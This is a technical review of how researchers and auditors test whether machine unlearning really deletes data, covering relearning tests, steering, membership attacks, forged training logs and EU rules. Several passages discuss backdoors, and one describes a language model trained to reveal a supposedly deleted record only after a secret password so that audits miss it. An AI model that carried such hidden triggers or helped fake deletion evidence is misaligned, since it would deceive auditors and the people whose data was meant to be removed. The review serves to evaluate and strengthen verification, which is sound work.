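Most unlearning methods come with no formal guarantee of deletion, so researchers have to test for traces of the forget set. They can probe the model's activations without changing the model, or they can run a relearning test, in which they train the unlearned model a little further and measure how quickly it regains what it seemed to have forgotten. This training can draw on information in any layer, including information that a probe of the last hidden layer would miss.

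### What fast relearning implies

Let R(θ, S, t) be a model's accuracy on the forgotten target after t steps of training on the data S, starting from the weights θ. With θᵤ for the unlearned model and θᵣ for a retrained one, the unlearned model's head start is

R(θᵤ, S, t) − R(θᵣ, S, t).

The inference from a head start to incomplete deletion has four premises:

1. The retrained model contains no influence of the forget set. Whatever it learns about the target during the test comes from S, with help from features it learned on the retain set.
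2. Both models train on the same data, for the same number of steps and with the same settings.
3. The unlearned model regains the target faster.
4. Nothing except the forget set's influence explains the difference.

It follows that the unlearned model still held something from the forget set when the test began.

Many experiments leave out the retrained model, so two other explanations remain possible. The network may learn the answer from the training data S, most obviously when S is the forget set itself. Or any competent network may be able to learn the target quickly by using transferable features, like those that let a new readout recognise airplanes in a network never trained on airplanes. A retrained baseline controls for both. When retraining is too expensive, as it usually is for language models, researchers can instead choose training data from which the network cannot learn the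 target.

The fourth premise needs checking even with a baseline. The two models also differ in their random seeds and in any side effects of unlearning, and those side effects might make a network respond more strongly to all further training. Testing several retrained models shows how much the seed matters. Training both models on a new target shows whether the unlearned model learns everything faster.

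Slow relearning doesn't show that the information was deleted. A model may still hold it but relearn slowly because unlearning damaged the network or left it in a state from which training progresses slowly.

### Facts that cannot teach one another

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that needs no retrained model. Earlier studies counted the training steps or examples an unlearned model needed to recover. Deeb and Roger object that such counts have no reliable baseline. If a model recovers after, say, 50 steps, the information may have been hidden in it or may just be easy to learn.

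They define removal for questions whose answers nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization began in 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the answer, θ the weights after the original training and U the unlearning procedure. Removal is complete if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0.

If the true year had been 1949 and the training texts had reflected this, the distribution of the unlearned weights would be the same.

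Deeb and Roger collect facts that cannot be inferred from one another and make a model unlearn all of them. They then retrain the model on some of the facts (T) and test it on the rest (V). Retraining on T can undo a general tendency to withhold such facts, but it cannot teach the answers in V. If accuracy on V returns, the answers must still have been in the weights after unlearning.

The main experiments used Llama 3 8B, with 628 questions in T and 157 in V. One dataset had questions about the years of twentieth-century events. Another used groups of MMLU subjects with little overlap, and a third was a version of WMDP without most of the questions that share information. The unlearning methods were GradDiff, RMU and training on incorrect answers, with settings that reduced accuracy on retained knowledge by no more than 5%. Unlearning used plain text, while retraining and testing used multiple-choice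 questions.

The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on V after retraining on T, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. It was at least 88% for every method on all three datasets. Even when Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until retained accuracy fell to 25%, retraining still recovered most of the years.

The recovery rate is not corrected for guessing, which gives 25% accuracy on questions with four options. If the original model scored 80%, guessing alone would produce a recovery rate of 31%. A rate of 88% would then mean an accuracy of about 70%, which recovers 83% of the original model's margin over chance. Correcting for guessing lowers the recovery rate but does not change the conclusion.

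The results differed for invented birthdays, which the model had learned by fine-tuning shortly before. RMU still had a high recovery rate, but GradDiff and training on incorrect answers had rates below 35%, not far from guessing. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially than pretraining does, which makes them easier to remove. They tried only one such dataset, but if the pattern holds more widely, benchmarks like TOFU, which also teach a model invented facts before unlearning them, overestimate how well a method would remove knowledge learned in pretraining.

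Real facts are less certain to be independent of one another than random birthdays are. Someone with a rough sense of history can rule out some dates, and multiple-choice options may contain clues that a model learns to use. These clues also help the original model, but they could still raise the recovery rate of a model that had lost the facts.

Deeb and Roger also checked that the test works when the information is known to remain. They froze the second half of a model's layers and taught the model birthdays until it reached 98% accuracy. They then froze the first half and trained the second half to unlearn some of the birthdays while keeping others. The activations passing from the first half to the second were therefore unchanged by unlearning. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining on some of them quickly raised accuracy on the rest to 83%.

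Low recovery would not prove that the facts were removed, because if a method hid each fact in a separate part of the network, retraining on T might not recover the facts in V. The design also does not suit abilities such as programming, because they do not divide into independent facts.

Some developers aim for tamper resistance by making relearning harder. *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui et al., 2025) attempts this by regularising the weights. Deeb and Roger tested another method, RepNoise, which adds noise to a model's representations of harmful text. After a wider search over training settings, they recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model. Even a successful defence would not amount to deletion, because a model retrained without the forget set has no special resistance to learning it.

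### Relearning from the forget set

*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) uses relearning to sort unlearning results into four groups, according to whether the forgetting is reversible and whether it is catastrophic. Forgetting is reversible if brief further training restores nearly all of the original model's performance on the forget set. It is catastrophic if unlearning also badly damages what the model should keep. The ideal is forgetting that is neither reversible nor catastrophic.

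Xu and colleagues tested six methods for making Yi-6B, a language model with 6 billion weights, forget a set of scientific abstracts and computer code. The original model's accuracy on this set was 78.9%. Gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the outputs on retained data lowered accuracy to between 66.2% and 71.0%, depending on the learning rate. One pass of training on the same set raised it back to about 77%. They conclude that the forgetting was superficial.

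This experiment has neither of the controls, since it used the forget set itself for relearning and had no retrained model for comparison. A retrained model might also have reached 77% after one pass, in which case even perfect deletion would count as reversible under the definition. Some methods also produced little forgetting to reverse. Random labelling never lowered accuracy below 74.3%, so its return to about 77% is weak evidence of reversibility.

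Xu and colleagues also tested relearning with equal amounts of retained or unrelated data. Performance still recovered, though more slowly than with the forget set. A model cannot learn the contents of particular abstracts from unrelated text, so this is better evidence that something had survived. But training on such text can repair general damage to the model's language ability, which would also raise accuracy on the forget set. Recovery above a retrained model's level would rule out that explanation.

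Their experiments with many unlearning requests in a row are more convincing. Gradient ascent and random labelling made performance collapse on both the forget and retain sets, and with moderate settings, relearning restored performance on both. A short fine-tuning run can't teach a language model that much from scratch, so most of the knowledge must have survived the collapse. Yet adversarial prompts, examples in the prompt and lower numerical precision all failed to recover it from the collapsed model. So when attacks that change the weights little or not at all fail, that is only weak evidence of deletion. In other runs relearning failed too, usually because unlearning had ruined the model, though Xu and colleagues found one case of seemingly irreversible forgetting without such damage.

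### Five images and ten retrained models

Yong and colleagues trained each network, including the retrained baseline, on five images of the forgotten CIFAR-10 class and counted the passes needed to reach 90% accuracy on test images of that class. SSD, one of the methods they tested, weakens the weights that matter most to the forget set. The table also includes their linear-probe results for the same methods.

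| Starting model | Probe, forgotten class | Runs that reached 90% | Passes needed | Accuracy on retained classes at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 45.1% | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58% |
| SSD | 70.2% | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83% |
| POUR-D | 70.2% | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78% |
| SCRUB | 46.0% | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |
| Amnesiac | 74.7% | 0 of 3 | – | – |

SSD and POUR-D relearned the deleted class sooner than any retrained model and kept more of the other classes. Yong and colleagues started all their CIFAR-10 training from weights pretrained on CIFAR-100, which should speed up learning, but the retrained models had the same advantage. The main weakness of the comparison is the small number of runs.

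The relearned SCRUB models may have learned only to give one answer. They scored at least 90% on the forgotten class and 0% on the others, close to what a network would score by giving every image the forgotten class's label. The retrained models had also lost much of their accuracy on the other classes. Since relearning used only images of the forgotten class, a model could reach the 90% threshold by shifting towards that label rather than by recognizing the class. A test that also required a minimum accuracy on the retained classes would distinguish such a shift from recognition.

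The probe and the relearning test gave conflicting results for Amnesiac. The probe, which was trained on all the data, could read the forgotten class from Amnesiac's activations far better than from the retrained model's. But training on five images did not restore the class within the budget in any of the three runs.

Those five images themselves provide information about the class. A test that uses none of the original training data would remove that source, and *Source-Free Class Relearning*, published in September 2026, studies this setting for class unlearning.

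### A backdoor below the edited layer

The backdoor experiments of Bhattacharjee and colleagues also show how a trace can remain after an edit. The network was a ResNet-18, and the trigger was a small white patch, a faint noise image blended into the picture, or a slight warp. The defender knew a tenth of the altered images, and retraining without that tenth did not remove the backdoor.

The defender instead applied the projection edit to one layer, using the known altered images as the forget set. Based on results on validation images, the defender chose a middle layer for the patch and the warp, and the last hidden layer for the noise. The attack's success rate fell from 94.6% to 1.5% for the patch, from 99.9% to 7.8% for the noise, and from 77.1% to 5.5% for the warp. Accuracy on clean images fell by at most 0.2 points.

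The edit does not change earlier layers, so it cannot have removed the trigger from them. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues fitted a new readout to the activations just before the edit, the patch attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 4% for a network trained without altered images. The noise attack succeeded 100% of the time, compared with 58% for that network, and the warp attack 44%, compared with 4%.

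They then trained the edited and clean networks further on batches of 120 clean and 8 altered images. The table shows the attack's success rate on validation images.

| Trigger | Network | Before training | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Edited, middle layer | 1% | 3% | 98% | 99% |
| Patch | Clean | 1% | 1% | 4% | 20% |
| Noise | Edited, last hidden layer | 9% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
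| Noise | Clean | 0% | 1% | 88% | 98% |
| Warp | Edited, middle layer | 6% | 10% | 66% | 91% |
| Warp | Clean | 1% | 2% | 8% | 49% |

The altered images in each batch teach the trigger, so the edited network must be compared with the clean one. After five steps, the clean network had learned the noise trigger almost as well as the edited network. For that trigger, only the first step provides strong evidence of a trace, with the edited network at 100% and the clean network at 1%. For the patch and the warp, the gap between the two networks is widest after five steps.

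A second control used new triggers of the same kinds, which none of the networks had learned. At the steps with the widest gaps, the new triggers worked on 1% to 11% of images in the edited networks and 1% to 8% in the clean network. The edited networks were therefore not much faster at learning triggers in general.

The noise probably returned sooner than the others because of the edit's position. Bhattacharjee and colleagues merged the edit at the last hidden layer into the readout, so one update to the readout could restore its response to activations that had never changed. They inserted the middle-layer edit as an extra layer that training could not alter, so the network had to carry the signal past it along other directions.

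A probe on only the final activations would have missed most of the patch trigger. After the middle-layer edit, a new readout on those activations restored the attack to only 3%, but five training steps restored it to 98%.

For SalUn and the warp trigger, the probe was a more sensitive test than relearning. SalUn reduced the attack's success rate to 1.4%, but a new readout raised it to 79%, compared with 2% for the clean network. After ten steps of relearning, the attack succeeded 38% of the time on SalUn's network and 49% on the clean one, so a relearning test alone would not have shown that the trigger was still there.

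### Restoring recognition by steering

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, try to restore a forgotten class without any training. They fine-tuned a pretrained image transformer on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They then applied 12 methods, including retraining, to forget birds in CIFAR-10 and gas pumps in ImageNette. The test works as follows:

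1. Encode the activations of a middle or late layer with a sparse autoencoder, and select the features that best indicate the forgotten class. There were 20 for birds. Removing them reduced accuracy on birds by 95 to 99 points, depending on the layer, and barely affected the other classes.
2. Run the same image through the original and unlearned models, and record the values h_orig and h_unl of each selected feature.
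3. Replace the feature's value in the unlearned model with

ĥ = h_unl + α(h_orig − h_unl), where α = 10.

4. Decode the result and pass it through the unlearned model's remaining layers.

If steering makes the model label an image from the unlearned class correctly, Jang and colleagues conclude that unlearning had suppressed the class rather than deleted it. Steering layer 8 raised accuracy on birds from 0% to 100% after unlearning by random labelling, from 6% to 100% after SCRUB, and from 0% to 63% after SalUn.

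However, the steering brings in information from the original model. With α = 10, the formula becomes

ĥ = 10 h_orig − 9 h_unl.

Suppose a feature's value is 2 in the original model. Steering leaves it at 2 if the unlearned model has kept it there, but sets it to 20 if unlearning has reduced it to 0. Steering is strongest where the least of the feature remains. The original model has processed the same image, so its features already indicate a bird. The experiment therefore tests whether the unlearned model's later layers can turn those features into the right label, not whether its earlier layers still produce them.

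Jang and colleagues produced their retrained model by fine-tuning the pretrained network on the retained classes only. The model labelled no birds correctly until steering raised its accuracy on them to between 95.7% and 99.6%, depending on the layer. They attribute this to features that persist from pretraining. Pretraining could have taught the network to recognise birds, but not which of the ten new outputs stands for them, and fine-tuning never included a bird with that label. So steering seems to have supplied at least some of the information it appeared to restore.

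Compared with this baseline, the results for birds at layer 8 provide little evidence of leftover memory. Random labelling and SCRUB were only about four points above the retrained model, and SalUn was more than 30 points below it. The results also depend on the dataset. On gas pumps, steering SCRUB at the same layer raised accuracy only from 0% to 0.3%.

A failure to restore the class is also ambiguous. EU-K, which resets some layers and retrains them on the retain set, stayed at 0% on both datasets at every layer tested. Jang and colleagues interpret this as effective deletion, but the retrained layers may not use bird features even if earlier layers still produce them.

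A more direct test of memory would multiply the unlearned model's own feature values by α, without using the original model's. A feature with a value of 0 would then stay at 0, so any restored content would have to come from the unlearned model. The same procedure on a retrained model would show how much recognition comes from transferable features.

### Knowledge that returns after later edits

A fact can also become more accessible when nobody is trying to recover it. In *Forgetting Is Not a Fix*, Schessl (2026) removed several facts one after another from three small language models, using AI Engram, a method that calculates which part of each weight matrix serves a concept and reduces that part. The edits first removed the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, then the location of the Colosseum, and then the link between insulin and the pancreas.

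Schessl measured the average loss on the tokens of the correct answer, where a higher loss means a lower probability. In Qwen2 0.5B, the loss for the Eiffel Tower fact was 0.05 originally and 8.91 after that fact was removed. It fell to 5.21 after the Colosseum edit and to 4.85 after the insulin edit. The probability per token thus dropped from about 95% to 0.01%, then rose to 0.8%. In Qwen3 0.6B, the loss first climbed further, to 13.20, then fell to 9.88 after the insulin edit. The effect was weak in TinyLlama 1.1B, which had barely learned the fact in the first place.

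The texts used for the later edits concerned other subjects, so the model could not have learned the answer from them. General damage to the model is harder to rule out. In one version of the experiment on Qwen2 0.5B, the Colosseum edit raised the loss on the insulin fact from 2.2 to 15.2 before that fact had been edited. Such a broad disturbance might raise the probability of "Paris" along with other city names. Measuring the probability of a wrong city in the same sentence would help distinguish this from a return of the fact. The study also used only one test sentence per fact and did not repeat runs with different random seeds.

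The effect of an edit also depends on the edits made before it. Schessl removed the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre from Qwen3 0.6B in both orders. The loss on the Colosseum's location, which neither edit targeted, was 0.85 in one order and 6.50 in the other. Schessl therefore recommends checking erased facts again after every later change to the model.

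## What an auditor can verify

A researcher testing an unlearning method usually has the original model and the forget set, and often a few retrained models. Someone who has asked a company to delete their photograph has none of these. What they or a regulator acting for them can verify depends on their access. They may only be able to send inputs to the model and see its outputs. They may have the weights, which let them compute any activation and train the model further. Or they may have the company's training record, which includes the data, the order of the batches and the weights saved during training.

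### One photograph, judged by outputs

A single photograph is the hardest case, because removing it barely changes most models. An ordinary membership attack applies one rule to all images, which makes it weak for any particular one. Hayes and colleagues (2025), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations to Avoid a False Sense of Privacy*, use a test called U-LiRA that has a separate baseline for each example:

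1. Train many models of the same kind on similar data. Half of them train on the photograph and then unlearn it with the company's method. The others never train on it.
2. Record the probability p that each model gives to the photograph's correct label, and convert it to log(p/(1 − p)).
3. Fit one normal distribution to the values from the unlearned models and another to the values from the rest.
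4. Compute the same value for the company's model and compare how likely it is under each distribution.

Suppose a typical photograph scores about 5 whether or not a model trained on it, while an unusual one scores −3 without training and 0 after unlearning. An attack that treats high scores as a sign of training would flag the typical photograph. U-LiRA would flag the unusual one, because its score of 0 is well above the −3 expected without training.

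Even so, the test gives only a probability. If both distributions have a standard deviation of 1 and their averages differ by 0.5, the best possible guess is right 60% of the time. For it to be right 95% of the time, the averages would have to differ by 3.3. The auditor also has to train many models and know the company's architecture and unlearning method. A regulator could demand this information, but an individual probably couldn't.

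Someone who has both the old and the new model may be able to tell which record the company deleted. The person who requested the deletion could use this as evidence that the company acted on the request.

Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Threat*, look for traces in the way a model responds to slightly altered copies of a forgotten image. For an image x with label y, they define the residual knowledge as

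r = Pr[m(x′) = y] / Pr[a(x′) = y],

where m is the unlearned model, a is a retrained model, and x′ is a copy of x with random noise of size τ. They estimate both probabilities from 100 noisy copies. A ratio above 1 means that the unlearned model recognises the copies more often than the retrained one does.

The forget set was half of one class. At τ = 0.013, too little noise for a person to notice, the ratio was above 1 for 11% of the forgotten images in a small five-class version of CIFAR-10, where the unlearning method was a linear approximation of the network (NTK). In the full CIFAR-10, where the method was fine-tuning with added noise, the ratio was above 1 for 8.5% of the forgotten images (about 160).

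These percentages are hard to interpret without a baseline. Exact unlearning only gives m and a the same distribution, but Hsu and colleagues treat it as if it made them identical. Two models retrained with different seeds also disagree about some images, so each would have a ratio above 1 on some of them. Only a percentage well above that of a second retrained model would be evidence of a trace.

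The count also seems to omit images that the retrained model never recognises, for which the ratio would divide by zero. Without noise, the NTK model mislabelled 7% of the forgotten images and the retrained model 13%, so the NTK model must have recognised at least 6% that the retrained model did not. Yet the reported share at zero noise is 0%.

Hsu and colleagues propose RURK, which lowers residual knowledge by training the model to misclassify noisy copies of the forgotten images. At the highest noise level on CIFAR-10, the RURK model mislabelled 62% of these copies, compared with 27% for the retrained model. However, an error rate that high could reveal which images were deleted.

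### What the weights add

An auditor who has the weights can train the model further and then test it again. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) do this for individual images in *Reminiscence Attack on Residuals*. They fine-tune the unlearned model on retained data at a tenth of the original learning rate, then apply LiRA, the membership attack U-LiRA is based on. They argue that many unlearning methods stop before the network has settled, so further training on retained images improves its performance on the forgotten images more than on images it never trained on. An auditor could ask the company for the list of retained images, which an attacker would have to guess.

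The table shows how often each attack correctly distinguished deleted images from unused ones, where guessing would give 50%. The forget set was a random tenth of the training images. CIFAR-20 is CIFAR-100 with its classes merged into 20 broader ones.

| Model | CIFAR-10, outputs only | CIFAR-10, after fine-tuning | CIFAR-20, outputs only | CIFAR-20, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 50.6% | 50.3% | 51.2% | 51.4% |
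| SalUn | 52.4% | 53.4% | 53.8% | 55.4% |
| Random labelling | 51.5% | 52.2% | 53.2% | 57.1% |
| SCRUB | 50.9% | 51.6% | 57.6% | 63.3% |
| Influence unlearning | 53.6% | 58.4% | 64.8% | 72.7% |
| Gradient ascent | 51.5% | 55.6% | 61.8% | 72.9% |

On CIFAR-20, fine-tuning helped the attack most where the outputs already indicated that the network had trained on the forgotten images. After gradient ascent and influence unlearning, the networks still labelled 75% and 82% of those images correctly, compared with 69% for the retrained model. Random labelling is a better test of what the weights add, because that network labelled 67% correctly, close to the retrained model's figure. After random labelling, fine-tuning raised the attack's accuracy by about four points.

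A positive result for one photograph is evidence, not proof, that the model once trained on it. When the attack on the gradient-ascent model is set to wrongly flag 10% of unused images, it correctly flags 44% of the deleted ones. If a photograph was equally likely to be deleted or unused, a flag would raise the probability that the model once trained on it from 50% to 81%.

This attack uses the weights for training but still reads the model's outputs, so it doesn't measure what the activations would add. In principle, the best test of the activations is at least as good as the best test of the outputs, because the network computes its outputs from the activations. In practice, a version of U-LiRA for activations would have to compare hundreds of numbers instead of one, so it would need many more models, or a summary such as CKA that doesn't depend on the choice of axes.

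### Why a pass proves little

A single test of a model's internals can detect a trace of the unlearned material, but to prove that no trace remains, an auditor would have to check every layer with every input and every way of reading the activations. Yong and colleagues therefore don't accept a test that finds no trace as proof. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report every layer, but their results still depend on the choice of inputs and probes.

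A dishonest company could train a language model to recite a supposedly deleted record only after a password of 20 letters and digits. There are about 7 × 10³⁵ such passwords, too many for an auditor to try, and for any prompt without the right one, the activations could look just like those of a model retrained without the record.

Even without any dishonesty, a network could also pass a membership test and still differ from retrained models in other ways. Xiao and colleagues' unlearning method first trains the network to make its activations for the forgotten images perpendicular to the original ones, then fine-tunes it on the retain set. Their membership attack was right only 50.5% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 53.8% on CIFAR-20. But a model retrained without the forgotten images would still recognise most of them, and there is no reason to expect its activations to be perpendicular to the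 original model's.

### The same weights from different data

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that even complete knowledge of the weights cannot settle whether a company trained on a given example. The argument runs as follows:

1. Each training step changes the weights according to the average gradient of a small batch of examples.
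2. Different batches can have the same average gradient, or nearly the same.
3. A company can therefore take every batch that contained the example and find a substitute without it that gives the same step.
4. With these substitutes, the log describes a training run that never used the example and ends at the same weights.

If "unlearned" means only that training without the example could have produced the weights, the model counts as unlearned before anyone has changed it, because batches without the example can replace those that contained it and yield nearly the same weights. Thudi and colleagues call this substitution "forging" and conclude that unlearning has to be a property of the procedure rather than of the weights.

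Exact forging is easy in a tiny model. Suppose a model has one weight w, and its loss on an example x is ½(w − x)². The gradient for a batch is w minus the batch's average, so the batches (1, 5) and (2, 4) give the same step from any starting point. A company that has to delete the 5 could claim that it trained on (2, 4) instead.

A network with millions of weights is much harder to forge, because the two gradients have to agree in every coordinate. The proof by Thudi and colleagues allows a small error and relies on large batches. If a single example's update has total variance σ², the average over b examples has variance σ²/b. By Chebyshev's inequality, a random batch's update is at least ε away from the overall average with probability at most

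σ² / (bε²).

If two batches are each within ε of the average, they are within 2ε of each other, so almost any two batches become interchangeable as the batch size b grows.

However, for σ = 0.01, ε = 10⁻⁶ and a run of 10,000 steps, the bound guarantees a 99% chance of forging the whole run only if each batch has about 10¹⁴ examples. Chebyshev's inequality is loose, so much smaller batches may be enough, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

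Thudi and colleagues tried forging in practice on a small network for handwritten digits. They drew many random batches without the chosen example and kept the batch whose training step came closest to the original step. With 1,000 images per batch, the distance between the resulting weights was about 10⁻⁶.

Whether an auditor would notice such an error depends on how precisely honest training can be reproduced. Graphics processors may add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) recomputed honest training steps for the same kind of digit network and found differences of about 10⁻⁸ on the same processor and 10⁻⁷ on another model of processor.

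When Suliman and colleagues forged whole batches at standard precision, the errors were at least 10,000 times as large as the largest errors from honest batches in all four networks they tested. Replacing a single example in a batch, as a company would do after one person's deletion request, was harder to detect. The resulting errors ranged from about 10 to nearly 100,000 times those from honest batches, but in a low-precision number format they were sometimes no larger.

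The forged steps were closest to the real ones when the model already fitted the example well, because the example's gradient was then near zero and substituting another example made little difference. But training normally uses each example once in every pass through the data, so the company would also have to forge the early steps, when the loss on the example was still high. It should therefore be hardest to forge the steps for the examples that changed the model most.

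The theoretical study *The Measure of Deception* (2025) derives bounds on the set of data points that would produce nearly the same update as a given point, and finds that this set is small. A random point is therefore unlikely to produce a close match, but a company could search for one that does. The bounds cover only a single replacement, so they leave open whether a company could deviate in one step and correct the deviation in later ones.

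Some definitions of unlearning based on weights would remain consistent even if forging were perfect. Exact unlearning is defined by comparing distributions of weights, and the same weights can be possible under two distributions but much more likely under one. Thudi and colleagues reply that a company could choose its batches so that the whole distribution matches. But ordinary retraining draws batches at random, without consulting an earlier run that used the deleted example, so a company that selects batches to imitate that run is following a different procedure.

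Their main conclusion therefore holds, since a claim of deletion has to specify the procedure. Their stronger claim, that approximate unlearning is ill-defined, does not follow if the definition fixes how retraining draws its batches. Certified removal already specifies the procedure, because its guarantee is a theorem about an algorithm, but the auditor still has to check that the company ran that algorithm.

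### Checking the record

Jia and colleagues proposed a log called a proof of learning to show who had trained a model. It records the batches, the settings, and weights saved during training. A verifier recomputes some or all of the steps and checks that the results match the saved weights within a small tolerance. Someone who has stolen only the finished model would find it hard to invent such a log. Faking a deletion is much easier for the company that trained the model, because it already has a genuine log and needs to alter only the steps that used the example.

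Baluta and colleagues would remove the tolerance. They argue that an honest step should be exactly reproducible with the original random seed, software and hardware, and they prove that existing forging methods cannot achieve zero error. Suliman and colleagues confirmed that honest errors disappear under these conditions if automatic tuning of the processor's operations is turned off. But on a different processor, the honest error was about 10⁻⁶ even with tuning off, so a zero-tolerance rule would reject honest companies unless the auditor had the same hardware. Suliman and colleagues suspect that exact forging with valid images is computationally infeasible, but they have not proved it.

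Checking a complete log takes about as much compute as the training did, and the log also needs a lot of storage. One of the networks in the study by Suliman and colleagues has 5.7 million weights, which take up 23 MB at standard precision, so saving them after each of 50,000 steps would take more than a terabyte.

Spot checks reduce the computation but not the storage. With 50,000 images and batches of 100, each image appears in one of every 500 steps. An auditor who checks 2,300 random steps has a 99% chance of checking at least one from which the company removed the image, but would notice the forgery only if its error exceeded the tolerance.

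Another weakness of a simple forged log is that it ends at the old weights, which real retraining would practically never reproduce. An auditor who had kept a digital fingerprint of the old model could therefore tell that the company had not retrained it.

A company could train a new model without the deleted example but choose batches that imitate the steps the example would have caused. *Verification of Machine Unlearning Is Fragile* (Zhang et al., 2024) shows that companies can satisfy verification schemes while retaining information from the deleted data. Its forging method replaces each deleted example with its nearest neighbour of the same class in the retained data. If the company really trains on these substitutes, the log is genuine, and an auditor who recomputes every step exactly will find no error. It is less clear how much information about the deleted example the model keeps,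 because an ordinary retrained model would learn much the same from a neighbour that was almost identical.

The company can protect its data during such an audit by using a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a computation was correct without revealing its inputs. Typically, the company first publishes commitments, short codes that bind it to specific data and weights without disclosing them. It then proves that it computed each training step correctly from the committed data, leaving out the deleted examples.

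A zero-knowledge proof of training does not by itself prevent forging with carefully chosen batches, because the proof would be true. *zkUnlearner* (2025), a framework for such proofs, therefore treats forging as a separate problem. In its "forgery game", the company wins if it finds a batch of retained data, of any size, whose gradient is close to that of a batch containing deleted data. The framework includes defences against two known strategies: the random search by Thudi and colleagues, and replacement by nearest neighbours. A more general remedy would be to derive the order of the batches from a public random number before training, so that the company cannot choose it. The main drawback of zero-knowledge proofs is that producing one takes far more computation than the training step it covers, which is a serious obstacle for large models.

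A proof about a training run also depends on the run's inputs. The initial weights must be random or come from a model that was never trained on the example. The list of deleted data must also be complete. If a second copy of the photograph had another file name, it would count as retained data, and the proof would still be valid.

### What data-protection authorities require

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, adopted Opinion 28/2024 in December 2024. Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training set, or obtain it through queries, even unintentionally. The assessment must consider all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use.

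National authorities judge each case separately. They examine the company's documentation, including records of how it selected the data and how well the model resisted known attacks. If the company developed the model unlawfully, authorities can order the company to erase the data involved or, in some cases, the model itself.

This standard can be weaker or stricter than equivalence to retraining. An image classifier could meet it even if its activations still carried a faint influence of someone's photograph, provided that nobody could use this influence to identify the person or learn anything about them. A language model could fail it even after exact retraining without one web page about a person, if the model had learned that person's address from another page. When a company publishes the weights, the means others are reasonably likely to use include probing the activations and training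 the model further, so testing only the outputs would not be enough.
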